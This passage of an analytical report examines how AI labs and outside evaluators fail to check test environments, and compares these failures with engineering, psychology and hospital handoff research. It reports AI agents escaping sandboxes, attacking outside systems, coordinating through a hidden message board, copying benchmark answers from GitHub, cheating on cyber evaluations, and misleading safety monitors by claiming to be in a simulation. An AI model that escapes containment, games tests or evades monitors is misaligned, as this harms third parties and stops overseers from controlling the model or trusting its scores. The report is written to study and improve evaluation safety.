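A handoff can also fail without anything leaving the test environment. The evaluator may receive the wrong version of a model, or the right version with the wrong settings, and a safety document then reports a misleading result.

Versions are easy to mix up because labs often keep changing a model while outsiders test it, sometimes without renaming it. In spring 2026 AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved training states, of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, gentic.news reported. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. The newer checkpoint's results on a second simulated network are a stronger sign of real change. It completed that one in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before, according to Shah (2026),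 in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

This was not a handoff failure, because AISI knew it had a newer checkpoint and reported the results separately. It would have been one if Anthropic had replaced the model behind the API partway through testing without telling AISI. AISI would then have combined results from two models into one score, and probably could not have detected the change through the API. Testing an unfinished model always carries a milder risk. For example, AISI's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 used a pre-release snapshot, so their results apply to the released model only to the extent that the two are similar.

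Safeguard settings can also distort a comparison between models. In July 2026, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared leading American models with Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a benchmark of exploit development, the best comparison models achieved the most severe kind of attack on 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 on none, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. But the American models ran without safeguards that their public versions have, as TechInformed pointed out, so ordinary customers cannot use the versions that were tested. The way Kimi K3 was hosted also restricted which tests the agencies could run on it, and its overall estimate rested on this one benchmark.

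The agencies disclosed these conditions, so a careful reader can allow for them, but someone who sees only the two scores may not know about them. The model that looked weaker in this comparison is also the one whose weights anyone can now download and run without outside filters.

The computing budget is a less obvious setting. AISI has found that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability and how fast the field appears to be advancing. In joint work with Irregular, AISI concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. If a lab's harness has a low default cap and the evaluator doesn't change it, the evaluator may report the effect of the cap as a limit of the model.

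AISI's faulty prompt could have done similar harm. A model that believes a task is impossible will probably do worse on it, and a lab that saw only the score would blame the model. Agents that reused accounts and instructions left by other agents caused another measurement problem, because their runs were no longer independent attempts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have detected this reuse from its own model's traffic alone. AISI's internal mistakes would have become handoff failures if it had passed affected scores to the labs without a correction, but nothing published suggests that it did.

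AISI disclosed the prompt error while explaining an attack on real people. Without the attack, the error might have gone unnoticed for much longer. A wrong version or setting may produce only a plausible score, without the traces outside the test that an escape usually leaves, such as victims or unusual network traffic. The public record therefore probably understates how often these failures happen. The unexplained gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores on Irregular's network simulations may or may not be an example.

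### Escapes with other causes

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident involved no outside evaluator. OpenAI was testing its own models in its own environment in July when its agents gained internet access, exploited vulnerabilities and entered Hugging Face's systems (Ahmed, *OpenAI Report Explains How Its AI Agents Breached Hugging Face Systems*, 2026). IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) adds that the agents had set up a message board in a file-sharing system. METR, which investigated with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

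Any misunderstanding behind the incident was therefore internal to OpenAI. The agents also had to break through real barriers, whereas the models in Irregular's tests found the network open. A lab can evidently lose control of a test with no third party involved, which counts against the idea that labs would be safe if they stopped sending models to outsiders.

The Kimi K3 escape is easier to misattribute. A US startup called Frontier Security ran the test, using a model that any developer can obtain, but press coverage tied the escape to Moonshot. Frontier had built its environment with Inspect, AISI's free open-source testing software, and expected it to block outside access. Ticong (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that the model found it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's official files and searched them for the answers.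 The model attacked nobody, but it undermined the test, because a score obtained this way is weak evidence of hacking ability.

The opening was an allowlist, a list of the only sites a network lets through. GitHub and other sites had been kept on it for maintaining software packages, according to *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily). Moonshot declined to comment.

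Frontier called the opening a leak in the sandbox. AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and replied that users of Inspect must configure it themselves, with the help of published guidance. Neither side's public statements establish who wrote the allowlist. If Frontier wrote it, Frontier overlooked its own setting and the mistake was internal. If the list came with the software, Frontier wrongly assumed that an environment it had received from another organisation was closed. That fits the definition of a handoff failure, even though the two organisations never discussed the test. AISI holds Frontier responsible for checking, but that doesn't mean anyone had told Frontier about the setting.

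Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, also suggested that Kimi K3's use of the opening showed weaker internal guardrails. This is doubtful because AISI had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations a few weeks earlier, and METR had found a lot of it in GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The cases compared

Of the known escapes, only the open connection in Irregular's tests is a clear handoff failure between labs and an evaluator. It recurred for six months and affected four labs, so counting it as one incident understates its importance.

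| Case | What was missing or wrong | Between whom | Handoff failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open connection in Irregular's tests | Knowledge that the network was open, and a clear duty to check it | Irregular and four labs | Yes |
| Invented company name that matched a real domain | An adequate, up-to-date check of the name | Inside Irregular | No |
| AISI: no stated limit on internet use | An instruction to the model | Inside AISI | No |
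| AISI: error in the prompt | Correct information about how to solve the task | Inside AISI | No, unless affected scores reached the labs uncorrected |
| AISI: old decision to allow internet access | A duty to reconsider it for more capable models | Mostly inside AISI, partly between AISI and the labs | In part |
| Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview | Nothing; AISI reported them separately | Nobody | No |
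| Government comparison of Kimi K3 with US models | Nothing; the agencies disclosed the different conditions | Nobody | No |
| Two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's simulations | Possibly the settings behind each score | Possibly Irregular, OpenAI and their readers | Unknown |
| Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3 | Knowledge that the allowlist included GitHub | Frontier and whoever wrote the list; not Moonshot | Only if Frontier inherited the list |
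| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Effective containment | Inside OpenAI | No |
| METR's stolen key and exposed access point | Protection of METR's own systems | Inside METR | No |

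## Why do two competent organisations both fail to check the same thing?

Irregular could have tested whether its network was closed, and each of the four labs could have asked for proof. As far as anyone has disclosed, none of them did so between January and July 2026. Carelessness is a poor explanation for five organisations missing the same fault, though it might explain a lapse at one. Research in safety engineering, management, psychology and nuclear security offers explanations based more on how people divide work. These partly overlap, but they differ on how much a second organisation helps, and so on what needs fixing.

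### Gaps and overlaps between duties

In 1987 Jacques Leplat suggested that accidents are most likely where the duties of two controllers meet. A controller is anything that steers a process, such as a person, a department or a computer. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) built on Leplat's idea and separated boundary areas from overlap areas. In a boundary area, each controller runs its own process and it is unclear who controls what lies between the two. In an overlap area, both controllers act on the same process.

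Leplat gives the example of an iron and steel plant that had frequent accidents at the boundary between its blast furnace and transport departments. A broken signal no longer showed transport workers the state of the furnace. It stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it.

Leveson's example of an overlap is an airliner approaching Bangalore. The pilot switched off his flight director, an instrument that guides the crew, and assumed the co-pilot would switch off the other one. The co-pilot didn't, and the aircraft entered a descent mode the pilot had not intended, which contributed to a crash short of the runway.

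In Leplat's study of the steel industry, 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where groups worked together, although these were only a small percentage of all work areas. This suggests that sharing an area contributes to incidents, but the shared areas may be more dangerous for other reasons. A place where wagons meet molten iron would be risky even under a single manager.

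Leveson also cites Faverge, who linked the problem to the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. With more levels, communication gets harder and uncertainty grows. The two departments in the steel plant had a common manager at some level, but a lab and an outside evaluator have none. If Faverge is right, the problem should be worse between them than across most boundaries inside a company, though nobody seems to have measured this.

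The boundary theory helps locate failures but doesn't fully explain why capable managers leave gaps. *Coordination neglect* (Heath and Staudenmayer, 2000) blames people's informal theories of organising, which lead them to focus on dividing a task and neglect putting the pieces back together. *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (2010), a scholar's post about the paper on the Organizations and Markets blog, points out that highly motivated people often fail badly at organising, yet research on motivation vastly outweighs research on coordination. If the problem is coordination rather than motivation, bigger rewards and penalties may do little to solve it.

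In a hacking test, the lab may write the prompt while the evaluator builds the network. Each can do its part well by its own standards, and the prompt can still contain a false statement about the network. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the lab's prompt with the evaluator's network settings, and that may not be part of either organisation's job.

Heath and Staudenmayer describe general human tendencies and don't estimate how often joint projects fail. Their argument is also easy to apply after the fact, since almost any failure between two organisations can look like neglected coordination.

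### When someone else could act

A different explanation is that people notice a problem but feel less pressure to deal with it because others could. The standard evidence is an experiment at New York University, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be other students but were recordings. One of these supposed students mentioned being prone to seizures and later appeared to have one. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing.

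Among students who believed that they alone could hear the victim, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other bystander and 31% of those who believed there were four others. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166 seconds.

This effect is called *diffusion of responsibility*. Darley and Latané suggested that the duty to help and the potential blame both spread across everyone present, and that each person can suppose somebody else has already acted. Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent.

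The finding is less alarming for two bystanders than for five. A lone bystander fails to act in 15% of cases. If two bystanders each act 62% of the time, independently, both fail to act in about 14%. Darley and Latané did a similar calculation and concluded that a victim was about as likely to get help from one bystander as from two. On these figures, diffusion of responsibility could make a second organisation nearly useless, but it wouldn't make two organisations worse than one.

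The other bystander's expertise also made no detectable difference. In one version, the other voice belonged to a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward, and all five real students who heard it went for help. Five people are too few to settle the question, but the result does not support the natural guess that a lab relaxes because its evaluator specialises in security.

Applying this to organisations needs some justification. The students had a few minutes to react and no assigned duties, whereas companies have months, contracts and staff whose job is to check things. More importantly, the students heard a cry for help, while a badly configured network gives no such warning. The situations are still similar in that a lab usually can't see whether an evaluator has tested its network, just as the students couldn't see whether anyone had gone for help.

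### Why a second safeguard can disappoint

Engineers add redundancy, meaning spare or duplicate safeguards, so that one will work when another fails. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this can backfire. Sagan's paper questioned the push for more guards at US nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it described three ways in which extra guards might produce less security:

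- *Common-mode error*: a single cause defeats several safeguards at once.
- *Social shirking*: each guard makes less effort because others are on duty.
- *Overcompensation*: people who feel well protected take greater risks.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often real guards behave that way.

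Bunn's reply, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), added other possible harms of more guards, such as guards no longer believing that they are valued members of a team. Bunn cited some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that such effects had occurred at some US commercial plants. But Bunn also pointed out that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit, and that these arguments show only that the number needs careful thought. Likewise, Sagan's mechanisms seem to be only a weak reason to omit a second check in AI testing, though they are a reason to design it carefully.

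Common-mode error is the mechanism that matters most for AI tests, because many safeguards can depend on one belief. Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the transcripts of its incidents. The monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness would have missed the attack by Mythos 5, because they would have made the same mistake as the model and accepted its written claims to be in a simulation.

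Extra safeguards can also introduce faults. Leveson cites flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software. Every software problem in those tests came from the system that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

### A model of mutual reliance

A small calculation shows how two sensible parties can end up with no check at all. Every number in it is invented.

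Suppose there is a 2% chance that a test environment contains a serious fault, which would cost the lab and the evaluator 1,000,000 each. A check costs 5,000 and catches 90% of faults. A party working alone faces an expected loss of 20,000 (2% of 1,000,000). The check would cut this by 18,000, to 2,000. That is more than the check costs, so the party runs it.

If the party believes the other side has already done the same check, it puts its expected loss at only 2,000. Its own check would catch 90% of the remaining faults and save 1,800, which is less than the check costs, so the party skips it. If the other side reasons the same way, nobody checks, and each party has an expected loss of 20,000 while believing it is 2,000.

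| Who checks | Share of faults that get through | Checks plus expected losses, both parties together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither party | 100% | 40,000 |
| One party | 10% | 9,000 |
| Both, independently | 1% | 10,400 |
| Both, with a shared blind spot | About 5% | About 12,100 |

The last row assumes that half the faults each check misses are ones neither check could ever find. This could happen if both companies tested only the machine the model works from, but the way out ran through a different machine, as it did in one of Anthropic's incidents.

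With these numbers, the two parties together do best with a single check, so it is reasonable for one party to skip a check that the other performs. The damage occurs when a party skips a check because it mistakenly believes the other is doing it.

To skip the check, a party also has to be fairly confident that the other side has done it. If *b* is the probability it gives to that, its own check saves 18,000 × (1 − 0.9*b*), which falls below 5,000 only when *b* is above about 0.8. Two parties with accurate beliefs could not both keep skipping the check, because each would realise that the other wasn't doing it. So the model has to include a reason why their beliefs stay wrong.

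If, hypothetically, 49 out of 50 unchecked AI testing environments are fine, experience will seem to confirm that somebody is checking them. When a fault does occur, it may be invisible to both the lab and the evaluator, and even the victim may not notice it. Anthropic reported in July that the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

A belief can also start out true. Leplat used the term *asynchronous evolution* for cases where one part of a system changes and related parts do not. An evaluator might test its network carefully for the first few projects and then stop when deadlines tighten, while the lab goes on relying on the old practice. (Practical drift, the gradual departure of daily work from written procedure, can have the same effect.)

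### What changes the outcome

An organisation that sees proof of the other's check no longer has to guess whether it happened. Suppose the evaluator normally sends the lab a dated record showing that every machine tried to reach the internet and failed. If the record doesn't arrive, the lab can no longer be 80% confident that the evaluator has checked, and its own check becomes worth the money again. If the record does arrive, the lab is right, on these numbers, to skip its own check, so there is still only one check and 10% of faults still get through.

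If the agreement assigns a check to the evaluator, the evaluator can't assume that the lab has probably done it. But the lab still has to trust that the evaluator did the check, and a rushed evaluator may not have. Naming an owner for each check therefore works better when the owner must also supply proof that it was done.

Making one party bear the whole loss also works, because that party can no longer assume that the other will check. Suppose the evaluator must cover the full 2,000,000. Even then, it would skip its own check if it believed that the lab had checked, because the check would cost 5,000 and save only 3,600. But the lab now has nothing to lose, so the evaluator has no reason to expect it to check. The rule can go wrong if the loss falls on the party that can't see the problem. A lab that pays for every escape but can't see into the evaluator's network can only demand proof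 or refuse to supply the model.

With the numbers so far, none of these remedies justifies a second check, but those numbers exclude losses to the companies that the models might break into. Suppose a fault would also cost outsiders 3,000,000. The total harm is then 5,000,000, and a second independent check prevents 9,000 of expected harm and costs 5,000. The check is worth doing, but neither party would pay for it unless law, contract or reputation made it count the outsiders' loss. In August 2026 it was unclear whether any of these would. According to The Record, neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether any affected third party was considering legal action.

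### Which explanations fit the 2026 cases?

A gap between duties, together with neglected coordination, fits the Irregular incidents best. The strongest evidence is the company-wide effort to harden security that Anthropic began in early April 2026. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and, among other changes, set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic later admitted that the work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A company that didn't care about containment is unlikely to have done this much. Anthropic seems to have worked hard on its own side while a connection stayed open on the other.

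This is Anthropic's account of itself, and almost any failure between two companies can be explained by the boundary between them, so the good fit here is weak evidence. The explanation also accounts for the labs' behaviour better than Irregular's. If Irregular's engineers knew that the isolation controls were their job, as its chief executive's remarks suggest, then leaving them off was an ordinary lapse, and the gap between the organisations was in confirming that the controls were on.

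Common-mode error could also explain the failures, since all four labs depended on one supplier's setup. OpenAI reported that Irregular had told it of related incidents at other labs, all from the same testing environment. The number of affected labs is therefore weak evidence about how often such faults arise, and stronger evidence about the labs' checking.

The public record supports only half of the mutual-reliance explanation. Anthropic has acknowledged that it relied largely on Irregular's configuration, but nobody has published evidence that Irregular was relying on the labs to test the network. Irregular may have skipped the check because of its deadlines. In the model, even a party with no partner would skip a check if delay pushed its price above 18,000.

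People on both sides may instead have thought the fault too unlikely to be worth checking for. With the invented numbers, a party that puts the chance of a fault below about 0.6% doesn't check even if there is no other party to rely on. From the outside this looks exactly like mutual reliance, but it needs a different remedy, because naming an owner for the check would help little if the owner thought it pointless.

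Diffusion of responsibility is the hardest explanation to test, because doing so would require evidence that someone suspected an open connection and left the matter to others. Anthropic and Irregular both say they discovered the fault late. Interviews might not settle the question either. Darley and Latané's students knew that other people were listening and said this had not affected what they did, but the response rates show that it had. Engineers who sincerely deny having relied on the other company could be mistaken in the same way.

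Social shirking faces the same difficulty. Overcompensation seems unlikely to explain the removal of the models' classifiers, since AISI also removed them in a test where it knew the network was open. Wanting to measure a model's full ability is enough to explain the choice in both cases.

Asynchronous evolution describes AISI's own incident better than mutual reliance does, because AISI kept the same judgement about internet access as the models changed. Mutual reliance fits poorly because AISI had opened the network on purpose, so it had no closed network to verify.

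Internal messages and test plans could distinguish between some of these explanations. Anthropic has agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR's investigators, who may therefore learn what Anthropic believed about the network, but perhaps not what Irregular believed.

Until then, how people frame the question will affect the answer. Leveson warns that investigators looking for someone to blame often stop once they find a suitable person. Meta's phrase "a misconfiguration by Irregular" may well be accurate, but it doesn't explain why Meta didn't know. Anthropic is taking the opposite approach by designing its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In the model, this means setting *b* to zero, which makes a party's own check worth 18,000 again whatever its partner does. This is a good rule if Anthropic can follow it. But the practices it published in August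 only ask evaluators to test the sandbox before a run, and don't mention sending Anthropic proof of the result.

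## What does research on clinical handoffs show?

Hospitals have tried several remedies for handoff failures and counted the errors before and after, and medicine now has the largest body of controlled evidence on handoffs. The evidence is fairly good for structured handoffs when people train for them and colleagues observe them. It is much weaker for forms alone, and little of it covers organisations that can't inspect each other's work.

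### What gets lost at a change of shift

When a hospital shift ends, the doctor going home briefs the doctor taking over. They discuss each patient in turn, usually with a written list, covering what is wrong, what still needs doing and what might happen overnight. Limits on trainees' working hours have made these briefings more frequent.

Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) interviewed interns (doctors in their first year of training) at the University of Chicago for *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*. Outgoing interns predicted what their replacements would name as the most important information about each patient, and why, and the incoming interns then answered for themselves. In 52 interviews covering 72 patients, the item that the outgoing intern considered most important was not communicated 60% of the time. The two interns also disagreed about the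 reasons for 60% of the items.

The handoffs took place under better conditions than at many hospitals. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the interns met for 10 to 15 minutes in a room set aside for handoffs, with more experienced doctors supervising. They could look at the written handoff during the interviews, so poor memory explains little of the result. The interns giving and receiving handoffs still rated the communication highly.

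The 60% figure probably overstates how much information was lost. It counts every case where the incoming intern did not name the item, but some interns may have heard it and thought something else mattered more. The interviews also covered only 59% of those eligible, at a single hospital. The overconfidence is harder to dismiss, because the outgoing interns were predicting their colleagues' answers and were wrong more than half the time. Chang and colleagues attribute this to speakers judging their own clarity by what they already know.

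The study shows that high stakes were not enough to prevent such misunderstandings. Boaz Keysar, a psychologist and co-author, went further, saying that people might expect high stakes to reduce them but that "the opposite is true". The study does not support that claim because it had no low-stakes group for comparison.

Handoffs successfully conveyed tasks 65% of the time and advice about what to do if something happened 69% of the time, but facts about the patient only 38% of the time.

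### The I-PASS study

I-PASS is a method for handing over patients, named after its five elements:

- *Illness severity*: how sick the patient is.
- *Patient summary*: what led to the admission, what has happened since, and the current plan.
- *Action list*: what the incoming doctor needs to do, or a clear statement that there is nothing to do.
- *Situation awareness and contingency planning*: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
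- *Synthesis by receiver*: the incoming doctor restates the main points, a form of read-back.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested I-PASS with residents (doctors in specialist training) on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, and published the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). None of the hospitals had a standard handoff method beforehand. Each counted errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then counted errors for the same six months of the year as the first count. The hospitals started in three waves between 2011 and 2013.

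Along with the list of five headings, the residents received a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and a computer module. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback, and the hospitals put up posters and built the five headings into their patient records or word-processing templates.

A research nurse on each ward looked for errors by reading patient records and orders, checking incident reports and asking staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change. They agreed on the type of incident 70% of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

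Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events (harm caused by an error) fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Harm from treatment that involved no error barely changed (3.0 to 2.8), as one would expect if better handoffs caused the improvement. Spoken handoffs went from 2.4 to 2.5 minutes per patient, and residents spent about as much time with patients and at the computer as before. Lack of time is therefore a poor objection to structured handoffs, at least after the initial training.

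Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third, from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, but medication errors, about half of the original total, did not change significantly. This may be because a diagnosis often depends on what the previous doctor noticed, while one person can get a dose wrong on their own.

Results also varied widely between hospitals.

| Hospital | Errors per 100 admissions, before | After | Change | Statistically significant? |
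|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 29.8 | −45% | Yes |
| 2 | 25.9 | 15.7 | −39% | Yes |
| 3 | 56.3 | 39.8 | −29% | Yes |
| 4 | 16.2 | 9.5 | −41% | Yes |
| 5 | 22.1 | 26.0 | +18% | No |
| 6 | 14.4 | 10.3 | −28% | Yes |
| 7 | 19.0 | 20.2 | +6% | No |
| 8 | 20.8 | 16.6 | −20% | No |
| 9 | 10.8 | 7.9 | −27% | Yes |

Handoffs became more complete at all nine hospitals, but errors did not clearly fall at three of them. The researchers could not say why. They suggested three possible reasons: uneven use of the method, differences in how hospitals found errors, and too few admissions to detect a change.

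Hospitals 1 and 3 began with error rates more than twice those of any other hospital. Without them, the combined rate falls from 17.3 to 15.1 per 100 admissions, a drop of 13% instead of 23%. Unusually high rates tend to fall on their own, so the 23% figure may overstate the effect, although hospitals with more errors may have had more room to improve.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual, and the nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in. Other changes at the same time could also have reduced errors. The staggered start and the steady rate of unpreventable harm make this less likely, and I-PASS probably caused most of the improvement. But because the hospitals introduced everything together, nobody can tell how much came from the five headings and how much from the workshops, the observers or the posters.

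### Does it work elsewhere?

The researchers then introduced I-PASS at 32 hospitals, including adult wards and community hospitals. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) reported in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* that the share of spoken handoffs that usually or always included all five elements rose from 20% to 66%. Observers rated the receiver's synthesis as very good or excellent in 31% of observations before the programme and 83% afterwards. Outside mentors coached each hospital for about 18 months.

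Harm that residents blamed on bad handoffs fell by 47%. Minor events fell from 17.5 to 9.3 per doctor per year, and major ones from 1.7 to 0.9. These figures are weaker evidence than those from the nine hospitals because they come from surveys of residents, who knew that the programme was under way, and only 58.6% of the surveys were returned. The starting figures come from 245 reports, each typically covering two to four weeks, or only about 16 to 32 major events in total. In community hospitals, the fall could have been due to chance (p = .069).

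Several researchers also hold shares or options in a company that sells I-PASS training, though statisticians with no ties to the company did the analysis. The study is good evidence that coaching changes how people hand over patients, but weaker evidence that it cuts harm by half.

Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in an orthopaedic programme, reported in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*. In the 705 electronic handoffs they examined, eight of nine elements were still clearly better after 18 months, but readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. Many things besides a handoff determine whether a patient returns to hospital, so this result is only weak evidence against I-PASS.

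Using the format also doesn't guarantee a good handoff. In *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, chief residents watched 38 sessions that followed I-PASS and saw failures in half of them. The most common failure was a missing contingency plan, in 12 sessions. In 10 sessions, someone passed on incorrect information about a patient.

Read-back has less direct support than its reputation suggests. It became more common at all nine hospitals in the 2014 study, and its quality improved greatly in the 2023 one, but both studies introduced it together with other changes, so neither isolates its effect. *Development and pilot evaluation of a structured curriculum for surgical handover* describes a Dublin pilot that taught read-back to surgical interns in a one-hour session. The 35 interns who completed both surveys felt more confident about summarising a handover afterwards,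 but given the Chicago results, their confidence is weak evidence. The case for read-back rests mainly on the rationale that speakers are poor judges of what listeners have understood.

### Handovers in the operating theatre

Other researchers have asked whether patients do worse when a handoff happens at all. Anaesthesia is well suited to this question because some operations outlast the anaesthetist's shift.

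The largest study in the review *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) is a cohort study by Jones and colleagues of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario between 2009 and 2015. In 5,941 cases, the first anaesthetist handed over completely and did not return. Within 30 days, 44% of those patients had died, gone back into hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others.

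But operations with a handover were longer, averaging 321 minutes against 199 for the rest, and more often urgent (42% against about 27%). When Jones and colleagues adjusted for these and other differences, the gap in bad outcomes shrank from about 14 percentage points to 6.8. That still means one extra patient with a bad outcome for every 15 handovers.

The adjustment could use only data from hospital and billing records. Two five-hour operations can look alike in those records even if one was planned to last five hours and the other overran because the patient bled. The second is more likely to run past the end of a shift and to end badly, so the handover can appear to have caused harm that came from the bleeding.

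The HandiCAP trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,817 patients at 12 German centres to either a complete handover or none. ESAIC, the European society of anaesthetists, reported that 30% of patients in the handover group and 33% in the no-handover group had one of the bad outcomes, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The trial and the Ontario study disagree by more than the trial's small size can explain. Zou and colleagues list the trial's result as an odds ratio of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.10. A value above 1 would mean that handovers did harm. Converted to the same measure, the adjusted Ontario result is about 1.37, well above that range. Either the Ontario figure still contains some bias, or the German handovers were safer.

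Both are probably true. The German trial left out operations at night and at weekends, when tired staff may hand over badly. In a seminar summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials, its lead investigator, Melanie Meersch-Dini, said that German hospitals have an anaesthetist in the operating room and a senior one supervising three or four rooms. Someone who already knew the case could therefore remain responsible when the anaesthetist in the room changed. In Ontario, one physician typically looks after one patient directly, so a complete handover could leave nobody on the anaesthesia side who had been there from the start. The German researchers also told staff what information to pass on, though not how, which may have made the handovers better than usual.

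The trial is therefore good evidence that a daytime handover under a continuing supervisor does little harm. It is much weaker evidence that the same is true when a tired anaesthetist hands over to an unfamiliar colleague at night. It provides no evidence that standard protocols help, because none of the 12 centres used one.

Zou and colleagues pooled eight studies, including this trial, and concluded that handovers raise the combined risk of death and complications by 44%. A sensible average should be much lower, because the adjusted estimates for seven of the eight studies run from 0.89 to 1.23, and only a small study of colorectal surgery reaches 1.44. The review may have pooled some unadjusted figures. The results also differed so much between studies that a single average means little.

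*Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults*, a second Ontario cohort study, covered 102,156 heart operations and linked handovers to more deaths at 30 days and at one year. It adds only limited support to the first study because it drew on the same province and overlapping years, so some of the patients were probably the same. Like the first study, it did not assign patients to handovers at random.

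### When a province adopted a form

Checklists are cheaper than 18 months of coaching. In 2009 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams. Like a handoff tool, it is meant to make people say and confirm things they might otherwise assume. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* recounts the early results, in which deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

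Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Mortality, which had been 0.71% according to NEJM Journal Watch, did not change significantly, and neither did readmissions or emergency visits.

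Staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reported on an editorial in which Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted the hospitals' own claims of full compliance. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the early study found large benefits even though its teams also skipped some items. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, because their starting death rate was less than half that in the earlier study. And three months is a short time to change how surgical teams talk to each other.

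Motivation may also matter. The 32 hospitals in the later I-PASS study had applied to take part, and the organisers chose them from 80 applicants partly for their institutional support. Ontario's hospitals were responding to a provincial policy. If AI labs and evaluators adopt a handoff form because a regulator or a contract requires one, their results may be closer to Ontario's than to those of the I-PASS hospitals.

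### What carries over to AI testing

The interns in Chicago passed on plain facts worst, so a handoff record for AI tests should probably contain more tasks. "The network is closed" is a plain fact. "Before the first run, confirm that no machine can reach the internet" is a task, and it also gives the receiver a chance to discover that the network is still open.

Contingency plans, as used in clinical handoffs, also suit handoffs between labs and evaluators. In two of Anthropic's four incidents, the model lost access to its target before it attacked anyone else. The lab and the evaluator could have agreed beforehand to end the run if a target stopped responding. Following that plan doesn't require knowing whether the network is open, so it could have worked while both companies were still mistaken about that.

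Receiver synthesis, or read-back, would help when two organisations use a word such as "sandboxed" differently. If the lab replies "so the model has no route to the internet", the evaluator can correct it immediately. But read-back only compares what two people believe, so if both wrongly believe the network is closed, they will confirm the mistake and carry on. If that was the case with Anthropic and Irregular, even a perfect read-back might have changed nothing.

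Organisations are most likely to drop observation, because it takes senior people's time. The 32 hospitals each observed an average of nearly ten spoken handoffs a month. A lab and an evaluator hand over far less often, but somebody outside the project could still listen to the call and point out questions that nobody asked. Without that feedback, a handoff form could easily make no measurable difference, as happened with Ontario's checklists.

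Other conditions that helped the hospitals are missing in AI testing. Residents on the same ward share a profession, so they mostly use terms the same way, and they have no trade secrets to keep from each other. They also share an employer, which could order everyone on a ward to use I-PASS and send the same observers to watch both sides of a handoff. No manager has that authority over both a lab and an outside evaluator.

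Access to the patient matters even more, because a doctor who receives wrong information can examine the patient, so many errors last only until the next visit. A lab and an outside evaluator can't inspect each other's systems in this way, so a false statement in their handoff can go uncorrected for months, as one did in 2026.

Another difference is that a doctor ending a shift hands over responsibility for all of a patient's care, while a lab and an evaluator each continue to control part of the test. A transfer between two hospitals is somewhat closer to the lab and evaluator's situation, and Starmer and colleagues list such transfers among the more complex handoffs that need further study.

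Hospitals could measure their progress because errors were common. The nine I-PASS hospitals recorded 1,349 errors in their first six-month counts, enough to detect a fall of 23%. Known escapes from AI tests are far too rare for progress to be measured this way. To get comparable evidence, labs and evaluators would have to count smaller failures, such as settings that differ from what one side told the other.

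## What do aerospace contractor failures show about unchecked assumptions?

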